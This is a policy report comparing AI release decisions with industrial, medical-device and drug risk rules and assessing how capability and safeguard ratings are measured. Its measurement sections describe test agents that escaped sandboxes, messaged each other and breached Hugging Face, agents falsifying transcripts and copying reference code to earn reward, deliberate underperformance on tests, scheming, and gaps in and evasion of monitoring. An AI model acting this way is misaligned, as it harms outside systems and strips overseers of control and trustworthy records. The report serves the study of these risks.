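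HSE describes the limits as guidelines and may allow an activity above them for exceptional reasons. In the 2000s, it estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors not to enforce risk reductions at sites where exceeding the limit was the only concern, but to encourage cheap voluntary improvements instead.

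The approach has nevertheless lasted. HSE (2025) said it was moving the framework onto its website and did not intend to change the principles. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has also made tolerable risk central to its own framework.

### The example under both tests

Safeguards reduce the invented model's yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000. Suppose its medical research saves 5 lives a year instead of 3. Simply weighing benefits against harms would permit the release, because the model would save 5 lives a year and cause 1 expected death. HSE's limit would forbid it, because HSE permits a yearly chance of at most 1 in 5,000 for an event that kills more than 50 people, and the attack's chance is five times that.

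HSE's withdrawn guidance extended the limit to larger accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit for an accident that killed 1,000 people would then be a chance of 1 in 100,000 per year.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected deaths a year | Simple weighing against 5 lives saved | Limit of 1 in 5,000 | Extended limit of 1 in 100,000 |
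|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| 80% | 4 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| 95% | 1 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| 99% | 0.2 | Permits | Just permits | Forbids |
| 99.95% | 0.01 | Permits | Permits | Just permits |

The disagreement arises mainly because HSE's limit does not depend on benefits. Simple weighing always allows a more useful model to carry more risk, but under the limit the developer could not release the model with its present safeguards even if the research saved 500 lives a year.

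The limit also depends on whether people die in the same accident. Suppose that software for routing delivery vans causes one fatal crash a year but saves 5 lives by getting medicines to patients sooner. Simple weighing treats the software and the AI model alike, but HSE's limit for large accidents would not apply to the software, because no single crash kills 50 people. HSE judges mass accidents separately partly because they can cause public outcry and a loss of confidence in the regulator.

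HSE's limits on individual risk would not stop the release either. One expected death a year in a country of 60 million people gives each person an average yearly risk of death from the release of 1 in 60 million, far below the 1 in a million that HSE considers broadly acceptable. HSE itself notes that the total risk to a population may be unacceptable even when each person's average risk is low.

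Suppose the developer improves its safeguards until they stop 99% of attempts, which just meets the 1 in 5,000 limit. It could then consider the cost of further improvements. Better monitoring that raised this to 99.5% would prevent 0.1 expected deaths a year, worth £165,000 at HSE's 2008 value. With a factor of ten, the developer would have to install the monitoring unless it cost more than £1.65 million a year.

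This bias towards safety makes sense when a safeguard costs money, but not when it leads to other deaths. Suppose a stricter filter would prevent the same 0.1 deaths but block a tenth of the medical research, and that tenth would have saved 0.5 lives. The loss is five times the gain, which is not grossly disproportionate at a factor of ten, so the developer would have to use the filter even though more people would die overall. A version of the rule for AI should therefore apply the extra factor only to financial costs.

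A limit can also lead to deaths by keeping a very useful model off the market. HSE's approach to railways suggests that the government should deal with such cases. If a railway raises its fares, some passengers may drive instead, which is more dangerous. HSE does not expect the railway operator to take this into account, but thinks the government properly could. Similarly, an AI developer could be required to obey the limit while the government decided whether the loss to patients justified an exception.

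### Safeguards before benefits in medical devices

Medical device manufacturers commonly follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk, last revised in 2019. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance. If a risk exceeds those criteria, the manufacturer has to consider safer design first, then protective features such as alarms, and finally warnings and training. The manufacturer of a radiotherapy machine, for example, should try to limit the dose the machine can deliver before it relies on an alarm or a warning in the manual.

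The manufacturer can use benefits to justify an individual risk only if the risk still exceeds the criteria and reducing it further isn't practicable. It may then gather evidence that the benefits of the device's intended use outweigh the remaining risk. If the evidence doesn't show this, the risk remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or its intended use. The manufacturer also has to weigh the device's overall remaining risk against its benefits.

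ISO 14971 is therefore more permissive than HSE's approach in one respect, because benefits can justify a risk above the manufacturer's own limit. But benefits can't justify leaving out a practicable safeguard. If the invented model's developer could practicably stop 99% of attempts, it could not stop only 95% and justify the release by the 5 lives saved. If it could not practicably stop more than 95%, those 5 lives might justify the release.

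The standard also defines benefits narrowly, as improvements to people's health, patient management or public health. Convenience worth $100 to each of a million customers would not count.

### Independent judgment in drug approval

Drug regulators don't set a single limit on risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a cancer drug that kills some patients, but would reject a headache pill with the same death rate. It considers how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist and how well doctors can manage the side effects.

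The FDA, not the manufacturer, decides whether a drug's benefits are large enough. The manufacturer has to show that the drug works, normally through controlled trials that compare it with a placebo or another treatment, and FDA staff review the results. An AI developer that applies its own benefit test does not have to meet any comparable standard of evidence.

The history of thalidomide shows how safeguards and benefits can change a regulator's decision. The FDA kept the drug off the American market in the early 1960s, while in other countries it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1998, the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. The drug was still as dangerous to a fetus, but the FDA now had both evidence that it helped a particular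 group of patients and a way to control who received it.

The FDA can also approve a drug provisionally and require the manufacturer to confirm the benefit later. In 2011, it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, this way. A later trial found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023. A regulator could similarly let an AI developer offer a model while the developer gathers evidence of the promised benefits. The regulator should probably set a deadline, since Makena stayed on the market for 12 years. The approach would not work for models with open weights, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

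### What AI rules require

The EU Code of Practice requires developers to set limits but lets them choose the limits. Under Commitment 4 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), those limits determine whether a signatory goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model.

For each systemic risk, a signatory normally defines a series of tiers based on what a model can do, and may also use estimates of risk. The tiers have to be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The European Commission also has signatories describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. If a risk isn't acceptable with a safety margin included, the signatory has to add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead.

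METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which draws on an earlier draft of the Code, shows what such a tier might look like. A model reaches its "unacceptable" tier for chemical and biological weapons if it gives non-experts guidance that significantly improves their chances of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Here "unacceptable" means unacceptable without adequate safeguards, so a developer could release a model in this tier after adding them. HSE's unacceptable region, by contrast, applies to the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

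The Code's recitals mention a model's beneficial capabilities once, in a passage where signatories recognise the value of targeted safeguards, such as those that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting biomedical research. Commitment 4 does not list benefits as a reason to accept a risk, and the Code relies on the AI Act's definition of risk, which covers only harm. A developer would therefore find it hard to justify a risk under the Code by citing the model's usefulness. It could still choose a lenient limit because it expected large benefits, but it would have to defend that limit to the AI Office.

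Like HSE, the Code sets a limit and also requires signatories to use good technology, often at least the state of the art. It calls for measures proportionate to the risk but has no equivalent of the gross disproportion test, so it gives less guidance than HSE on when a developer may stop adding safeguards to a model that already meets the limit.

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and does not require them to keep risk below an acceptable level. A developer could openly accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and still comply. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation such as breaking their own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law allows developers to weigh benefits but does not require it.

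New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. American courts often consider how useful an activity is when deciding whether its risk is unreasonable, so developers could probably have cited their models' benefits in their defence.

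The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and lawmakers enacted those changes in 2026. The final wording drops the ban and closely follows California's law, including its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. New York will regulate how developers manage and disclose catastrophic risk, but will not set a level of risk at which they must withhold a model.

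### A proposal for risk limits in AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noted that AI companies did not seem to use limits on risk when making major decisions. Companies that had decided which systems were too dangerous to release had relied on capability thresholds instead. A risk threshold would directly set how much risk is too much. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

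Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm people want to avoid, but they are harder to apply because risk estimates are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to choose capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those. If risk estimates improve, companies could use them more directly. The paper also urges regulators to explore risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide what risk the public should bear.

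In the invented example, the company might adopt HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 and expect ten people a year to attempt the attack. Each attempt could then have no more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. If safeguards stop 95% of attempts, the model could give each attacker up to a 1 in 2,500 chance without them. The company would look for test results that suggest a model has reached that level. The invented model gives each attacker a 1 in 500 chance without safeguards, which is five times that level.

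With this method, the company also knows when it should change the capability threshold. If the company found that a hundred people a year would attempt the attack, it would lower the threshold to 1 in 25,000. A company that had set a capability threshold without linking it to a limit on risk would have no clear reason to lower it.

Later proposals have taken a similar approach. In 2025, Campos and colleagues suggested that a developer set its overall risk tolerance, then choose measurable indicators of danger and matching safeguard requirements. For instance, a higher score on a test of hacking ability might require a monitoring system that catches a larger share of attacks.

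*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points to a choice between two general standards that affects whether benefits count when rating risk. ISO 31000, which covers all kinds of organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on their objectives, so it includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to Guide 51 because protecting human life is the main aim. A developer that followed this choice could still discuss a model's benefits, but could not use them to report a lower risk.

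### The objection that AI has no accepted number

A developer could reasonably object that HSE's limit was not designed for AI. HSE says the figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. Deliberate misuse of a chatbot resembles an industrial accident even less than those events do. The Frontier Model Forum also found in 2025 that developers had not agreed on a standard numerical definition of severe harm.

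It is also unclear what a limit for AI should cover. HSE's figure covers everything one company does at a site, or a whole pipeline or railway line. An AI regulator could apply a limit to each model, each company or the whole industry. If a limit of 1 in 5,000 applied to an industry of ten companies, each company would have to stay below about 1 in 50,000.

Supporters of a limit can reply that other industries once had no accepted number either. HSE first published its views on tolerable nuclear risk in 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield recommended it in his report on a proposed power station. HSE wanted the public to have an accurate account of industrial risks and how the authorities controlled them.

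The limit for large accidents also came from a decision about a particular place. Reports on the danger from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, led to a debate in Parliament. After the operators made improvements, ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable, and HSE based its criteria on that level. According to the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, Parliament defines the British attitude to major hazards, with advice from experts and from people who might benefit or suffer. A legislature could set a first limit for AI in the same way, by examining the risk from an actual model and deciding whether it was tolerable.

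A rough limit could settle many cases even if people disagreed about the exact figure. The invented model's 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack is 100 times HSE's extended limit for 1,000 deaths. A regulator that set a limit for AI ten times more lenient than HSE's would still forbid the release. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the model would pass even under a limit ten times stricter than HSE's. People would need to agree on a more precise figure only for models between these extremes.

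This reply is less convincing for the largest disasters. HSE's extended limit would allow a yearly chance of only about 1 in a billion for a pandemic that killed 10 million people. No developer could show from experience that its model met such a limit, and a limit ten or even a hundred times more lenient would be almost as hard to verify. A regulator might instead forbid the release of any model that could help start such a pandemic unless particular safeguards were in place. Benefits still could not override that limit, but the regulator would check the model's abilities and safeguards instead of an estimated probability.

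## How well either rating can be measured

A regulator that checked abilities and safeguards instead of probabilities would still have to measure both. A gross rating is reliable only if tests show what a model can do and how much that would help an attacker. A residual rating also needs a sound estimate of the safeguards' effect.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Many tests for biological risk consist of written questions. Leading models outscore experts on some of them, but answering a question about a laboratory procedure is different from helping a beginner carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this practical help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, with about half in each group.

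For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that served together as a proxy for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges, so the trial came close to measuring gross risk.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

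That interval is wide enough to change the meaning of a rating. If attackers without AI would cause 10 expected deaths a year, and AI multiplied their chance of success by the estimated factor, the model would add about 4 deaths a year on the middle estimate. It would prevent about 3 at the low end of the interval and add about 16 at the high end.

The trial also had too few successes to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. At the low success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 5.2% and 6.6% figures are therefore weak evidence that AI did not help.

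The trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more likely to succeed at an average task. It also shows that written tests can overstate practical help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

The trial can't show how much current models would help. Its results came out six months after it ended, and developers have since released much stronger models. Users may also have become better at using AI. The participants had four hours of training in using it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attack harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

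### Why a test result is a lower bound

If a model completes a task honestly in a test, it has the ability. If it fails, it might still succeed with better instructions, more time or further training, so developers treat a test result as a lower bound on ability. A high capability rating is therefore much easier to support than a low one. In the METR study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that this problem is growing and that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

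Testing models one at a time can miss what they can do together. The Hugging Face breach began during a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that use software tools) and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Together, they reached milestones that the investigators thought no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

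A model that recognises a test could also fail on purpose. Meta, for instance, clears a model that succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category of its first round of hacking challenges. A model that could solve 90% of the challenges but deliberately failed a fifth of those would score 72% and avoid the harder tests. Its score would still be a lower bound on its real ability, but no longer a close one. Extra training can draw out some hidden abilities, though testers can't be sure they have found them all. Anthropic also warns that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. If so, an alert threshold set slightly below a dangerous level could give little warning.

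Test recognition is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its results put no upper or lower limit on how often it might behave badly elsewhere.

Cheating causes errors in the other direction by inflating scores. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded the agent. Its score overstated how well it could write software, although its ability to get the original was itself worrying. Flawed tests can encourage cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

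### Turning tests of safeguards into a rating

A developer can test a safeguard against misuse by paying skilled people to try to get dangerous help from the protected model and recording how much work it takes. The developer then has to estimate how many real attackers would put in that much work, and how many of them it would catch before they got enough help to do harm.

Suppose testers need about 50 hours to get past the invented model's safeguards. The developer thinks 20% of attackers would keep trying for that long, and that its monitors would miss a quarter of those. The share who get through is 20% × 25%, or 5%, which gives the familiar residual risk of 1 expected death a year. Changing the assumptions has large effects:

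| Assumption | Attackers who keep trying | Share of those the monitors miss | Share who get through | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate | 20% | 25% | 5% | 1 |
| Attackers are more patient | 40% | 25% | 10% | 2 |
| Attackers are more patient and monitoring is weaker | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4 |
| Someone publishes an easy method | 100% | 25% | 25% | 5 |

The testers measured only the 50 hours. The developer could test its monitors with staged attacks, but it can't run an experiment to find out how long terrorists would keep trying. The last row is also a reason to repeat the tests after release, because a single discovery can make the original 50-hour figure irrelevant.

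Confirming that safeguards are very strong takes a very large number of test attempts. If testers fail in all of 300 independent attempts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. To show with the same confidence that safeguards stop 99.95% of attempts, which the invented model would need to meet HSE's extended limit, testers would have to fail about 6,000 times in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers who use similar methods, because testers who all learned the same techniques might make thousands of attempts without trying one that works.

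### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that a developer's own staff miss, but they depend on the developer for access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

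According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), they judged the risk to be low mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of the safeguards. They pointed to gaps in monitoring and slow human review. The low residual rating therefore rested largely on a low gross rating. If the next models are more capable and the safeguards stay the same, the residual rating will have to rise.

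Reviewers have also tested monitoring systems. Diario TI reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's system in March and found several weaknesses, one of which the company fixed within 24 hours. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, tested OpenAI's system between 21 July and 11 August. They found that about 10% of the internal traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has corrected most of the faults they found.

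A gap of that size would raise the residual risk in the invented example from 1 expected death a year to 2.9. If the developer had measured its 95% success rate only on the traffic it monitored, and the other 10% of traffic had no protection, the safeguards would stop 85.5% of all attempts.

Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its traffic, including the traffic that contained the incidents in which its models accessed real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. If a problem appeared in 100 transcripts, a sample at that rate would have only about an 18% chance of including any of them.

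METR had much better access when it examined Anthropic's claims about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the gross rating is therefore uncertain in this area, despite the better access.

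Other people can't easily check METR's judgment either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details could help rivals speed up their own research and so increase the risk. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but not from a regulator.

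### The Hugging Face incident as a test of containment

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its usual cyber safeguards and relied on containment instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and network controls were supposed to prevent unauthorised outside connections. With those controls working, the residual risk to other companies should have been close to zero.

The controls had begun to fail weeks before the breach, and OpenAI had several warnings:

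| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and gaining internet access that the company had not allowed |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
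| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents got past the controls again and reached the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems, which it linked to the attack the next day |

About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. The scale of the test helps explain how containment failed. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded, and it could then tell the others. The percentage of agents a sandbox holds, even 99.99%, is therefore the wrong measure of its safety if one escape is enough.

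The staff's response in June was as important as the technical failure. A residual rating that relies on monitoring has to include the chance that people see an alert and misjudge it. OpenAI says that in early July the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for handling incidents.

The known incidents are also not a full count of failures, so a developer that estimated its failure rate only from the incidents it had noticed would underestimate it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence of agents probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. Other researchers thought this went beyond what OpenAI had described in August, although OpenAI said it had disclosed the event. Diario TI mentions a British evaluation that linked agents from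 OpenAI and Anthropic to 19 unauthorised actions on the internet.

### Replaying the incident under new monitoring

OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and tested it on the recorded activity. In August, it said the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and on 29 October it gave a fuller account in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Business Today reports that in the test, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the alert "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

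The replay is good evidence that the new monitors can recognise this kind of incident, but weaker evidence that they would catch the next one, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it expanded the system. It also can't show that staff would have stopped the test, since they received an alert in June and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for pausing after serious alerts should help, but Diario TI reports that outside frontier training, alerts reach the people responsible only during working hours. That could be a serious gap if it applies to evaluations, since the breach began on a Saturday.

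Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay, according to Diario TI's October account of the monitoring system. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read many unredacted transcripts, but their review did not cover the company's planned fixes. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Independent investigators would need to resolve that difference before relying on the replay. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes address the causes, and thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

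A real incident in September provides better evidence. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The monitors limited the containment failure but did not prevent it, and one success can't establish how often they would miss something.

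OpenAI also tested the safeguards in the versions its customers use. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for Codex cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. These experiments measured how often a model tries to do harm on one kind of task, so OpenAI would need other tests to estimate the risk from a determined human attacker.

### How AI safety cases compare with those in other industries

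Developers hope to use safety cases to reach sound decisions from evidence of this kind. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the safety cases researchers have proposed for frontier AI fall well short of practice in other industries. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. In industries that use them, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system.

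Developers mostly use the AI versions to try to justify releasing a finished model. Testers look for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and if they find none, the developer argues that the model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, whose safety depends on engineers' careful decisions throughout development and not just on test results.

Under this approach, a developer would first list the hazards and try to remove them, for example by changing the training data so that the model learns less about weapons. It would then reduce the hazards it couldn't remove and record the remaining risk. A named "risk owner" would accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. The developer would also have to explain why each piece of evidence supports its conclusion, an explanation missing from some published AI examples.

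Supporters recommend safety cases for AI because safety cases have worked in other industries. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this record is no longer a reason to trust the result if AI developers leave out the methods those industries use.

The Hugging Face incident supports part of this critique, because the harm happened during testing and a safety case that covered only public release would have missed it. But the critique is aimed mainly at research papers and templates, and OpenAI has since called for safety documentation before training continues. A longer safety case also wouldn't supply the missing measurements. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries may not work for AI.

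Feakins and colleagues' example of risk reduction concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used a training method to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But the same fall could occur if the model had merely become better at recognising the tests.

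Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raises the more basic objection that safety cases, in his view, make people reason worse. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence of risk throughout development. Both sides worry that a company might decide to release a model and then write a document to justify it.

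### Which rating to trust for which harm

For cyberattacks, the evidence supports gross ratings better than net ratings. Testers can have a model attack realistic computer systems, and a successful attack directly shows what the model can do. The containment failures show how much worse safeguards can perform than estimated. A developer should therefore be cautious about discounting a high gross rating on the grounds that its safeguards did well in tests.

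The gap is smaller for biological weapons. Written tests are good evidence of what a model knows, but the laboratory trial suggests that they can exaggerate how much the model helps a novice. A residual rating has the same uncertainty and also depends on guesses about how persistent attackers would be. The gross rating is still better supported, especially as a warning that a model needs safeguards, but neither rating is precise enough to reliably estimate expected deaths.

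Risk from misalignment is even harder to measure. A high rating for relevant abilities would be credible, but a low one is reliable only if the model isn't hiding what it can do. Tests of its behaviour have the same weakness, and there are few records of how well monitoring works. For now, the case for low risk depends mostly on models' limited abilities, which developers are working to increase.

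Residual ratings are more reliable for frequent, limited harms, such as ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot. A developer that sees thousands of attempts a month can add a filter, investigate a sample of accounts and estimate how much fraud still gets through. It can correct the estimate the following month, which it couldn't do after a pandemic.

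## When the same capability helps attackers and defenders

Cybersecurity is also the area where a model's benefits are easiest to measure. A flaw that a model finds in a web browser is useful both to the engineers who repair the browser and to criminals who want to break into it. Engineers record the flaws they repair, so within weeks outsiders can count some of the good a model has done, which nobody can do for a medicine that might arrive in ten years. If developers can't show that benefits outweigh harms in cybersecurity, they will struggle to show it in other areas.

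In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide what to do with a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use such flaws to break into computers.

### Anthropic and Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It argued that a broad release would let attackers exploit the model, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Project Glasswing gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their software before similar models became common. At the launch, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It hoped the project would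 help give defenders a "durable advantage".

Anthropic's scaling policy no longer had a threshold for cyberattacks, so the company had no formal capability level to assign to the model. It still judged the residual risk. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing such a model and potentially causing severe harm. It gave this as its reason for withholding the model from the public, even though it expected large benefits for defenders.

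On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated that the company had yet to develop the safeguards needed for a general release.

A week later, Anthropic released the underlying model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The other version, Claude Mythos 5, has some safeguards lifted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

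Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, which may explain the seemingly odd timing. A safeguard that diverts a whole subject to a weaker model is much easier to build than a precise one because it doesn't have to tell defenders from attackers, but it deprives ordinary users of much of the defensive benefit. The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both models, so Anthropic's judgment was not final.

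### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It added in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that took control of the computer running the browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also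 found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical level concerns such targets, so the rating is based largely on OpenAI's own tests. Given the mixed evidence, choosing the higher rating was cautious.

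OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that block dangerous answers, applied stricter limits to risky accounts, and monitored the model for unauthorised actions. On prompts that other AI models had designed to defeat refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who kept trying would be more likely to get past the refusals but would still face the classifiers and account limits. Four outside companies tested the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches had found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them.

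The monitoring runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it can't automatically pause some requests that arrive through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to.

OpenAI's leadership nevertheless decided, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give vetted defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Like Anthropic, it claimed a large benefit for defenders but did not present this as a reason to accept more risk. It even expected the safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately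 intended.

### The rule that told OpenAI to halt

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. *Path to Astra* does not mention this promise but describes what the safeguards for such a model must achieve. They must robustly prevent attackers from using the model to write exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. They must also rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

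OpenAI could argue that this description satisfies the rule. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or include it in the framework. If a model is only forecast to reach Critical, the framework calls for extra safeguards during development but not a halt. OpenAI did not confirm the rating until 1 September, and by then it had paused some training for two weeks, delayed larger runs and moved its work into more secure environments.

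But development never stopped completely. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reported that some Astra training and testing already met the company's new security requirements, while a significant number of other activities remained paused. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed the rating. Whether this broke the promise depends on when OpenAI had specified its Critical standard, and it has not given a date.

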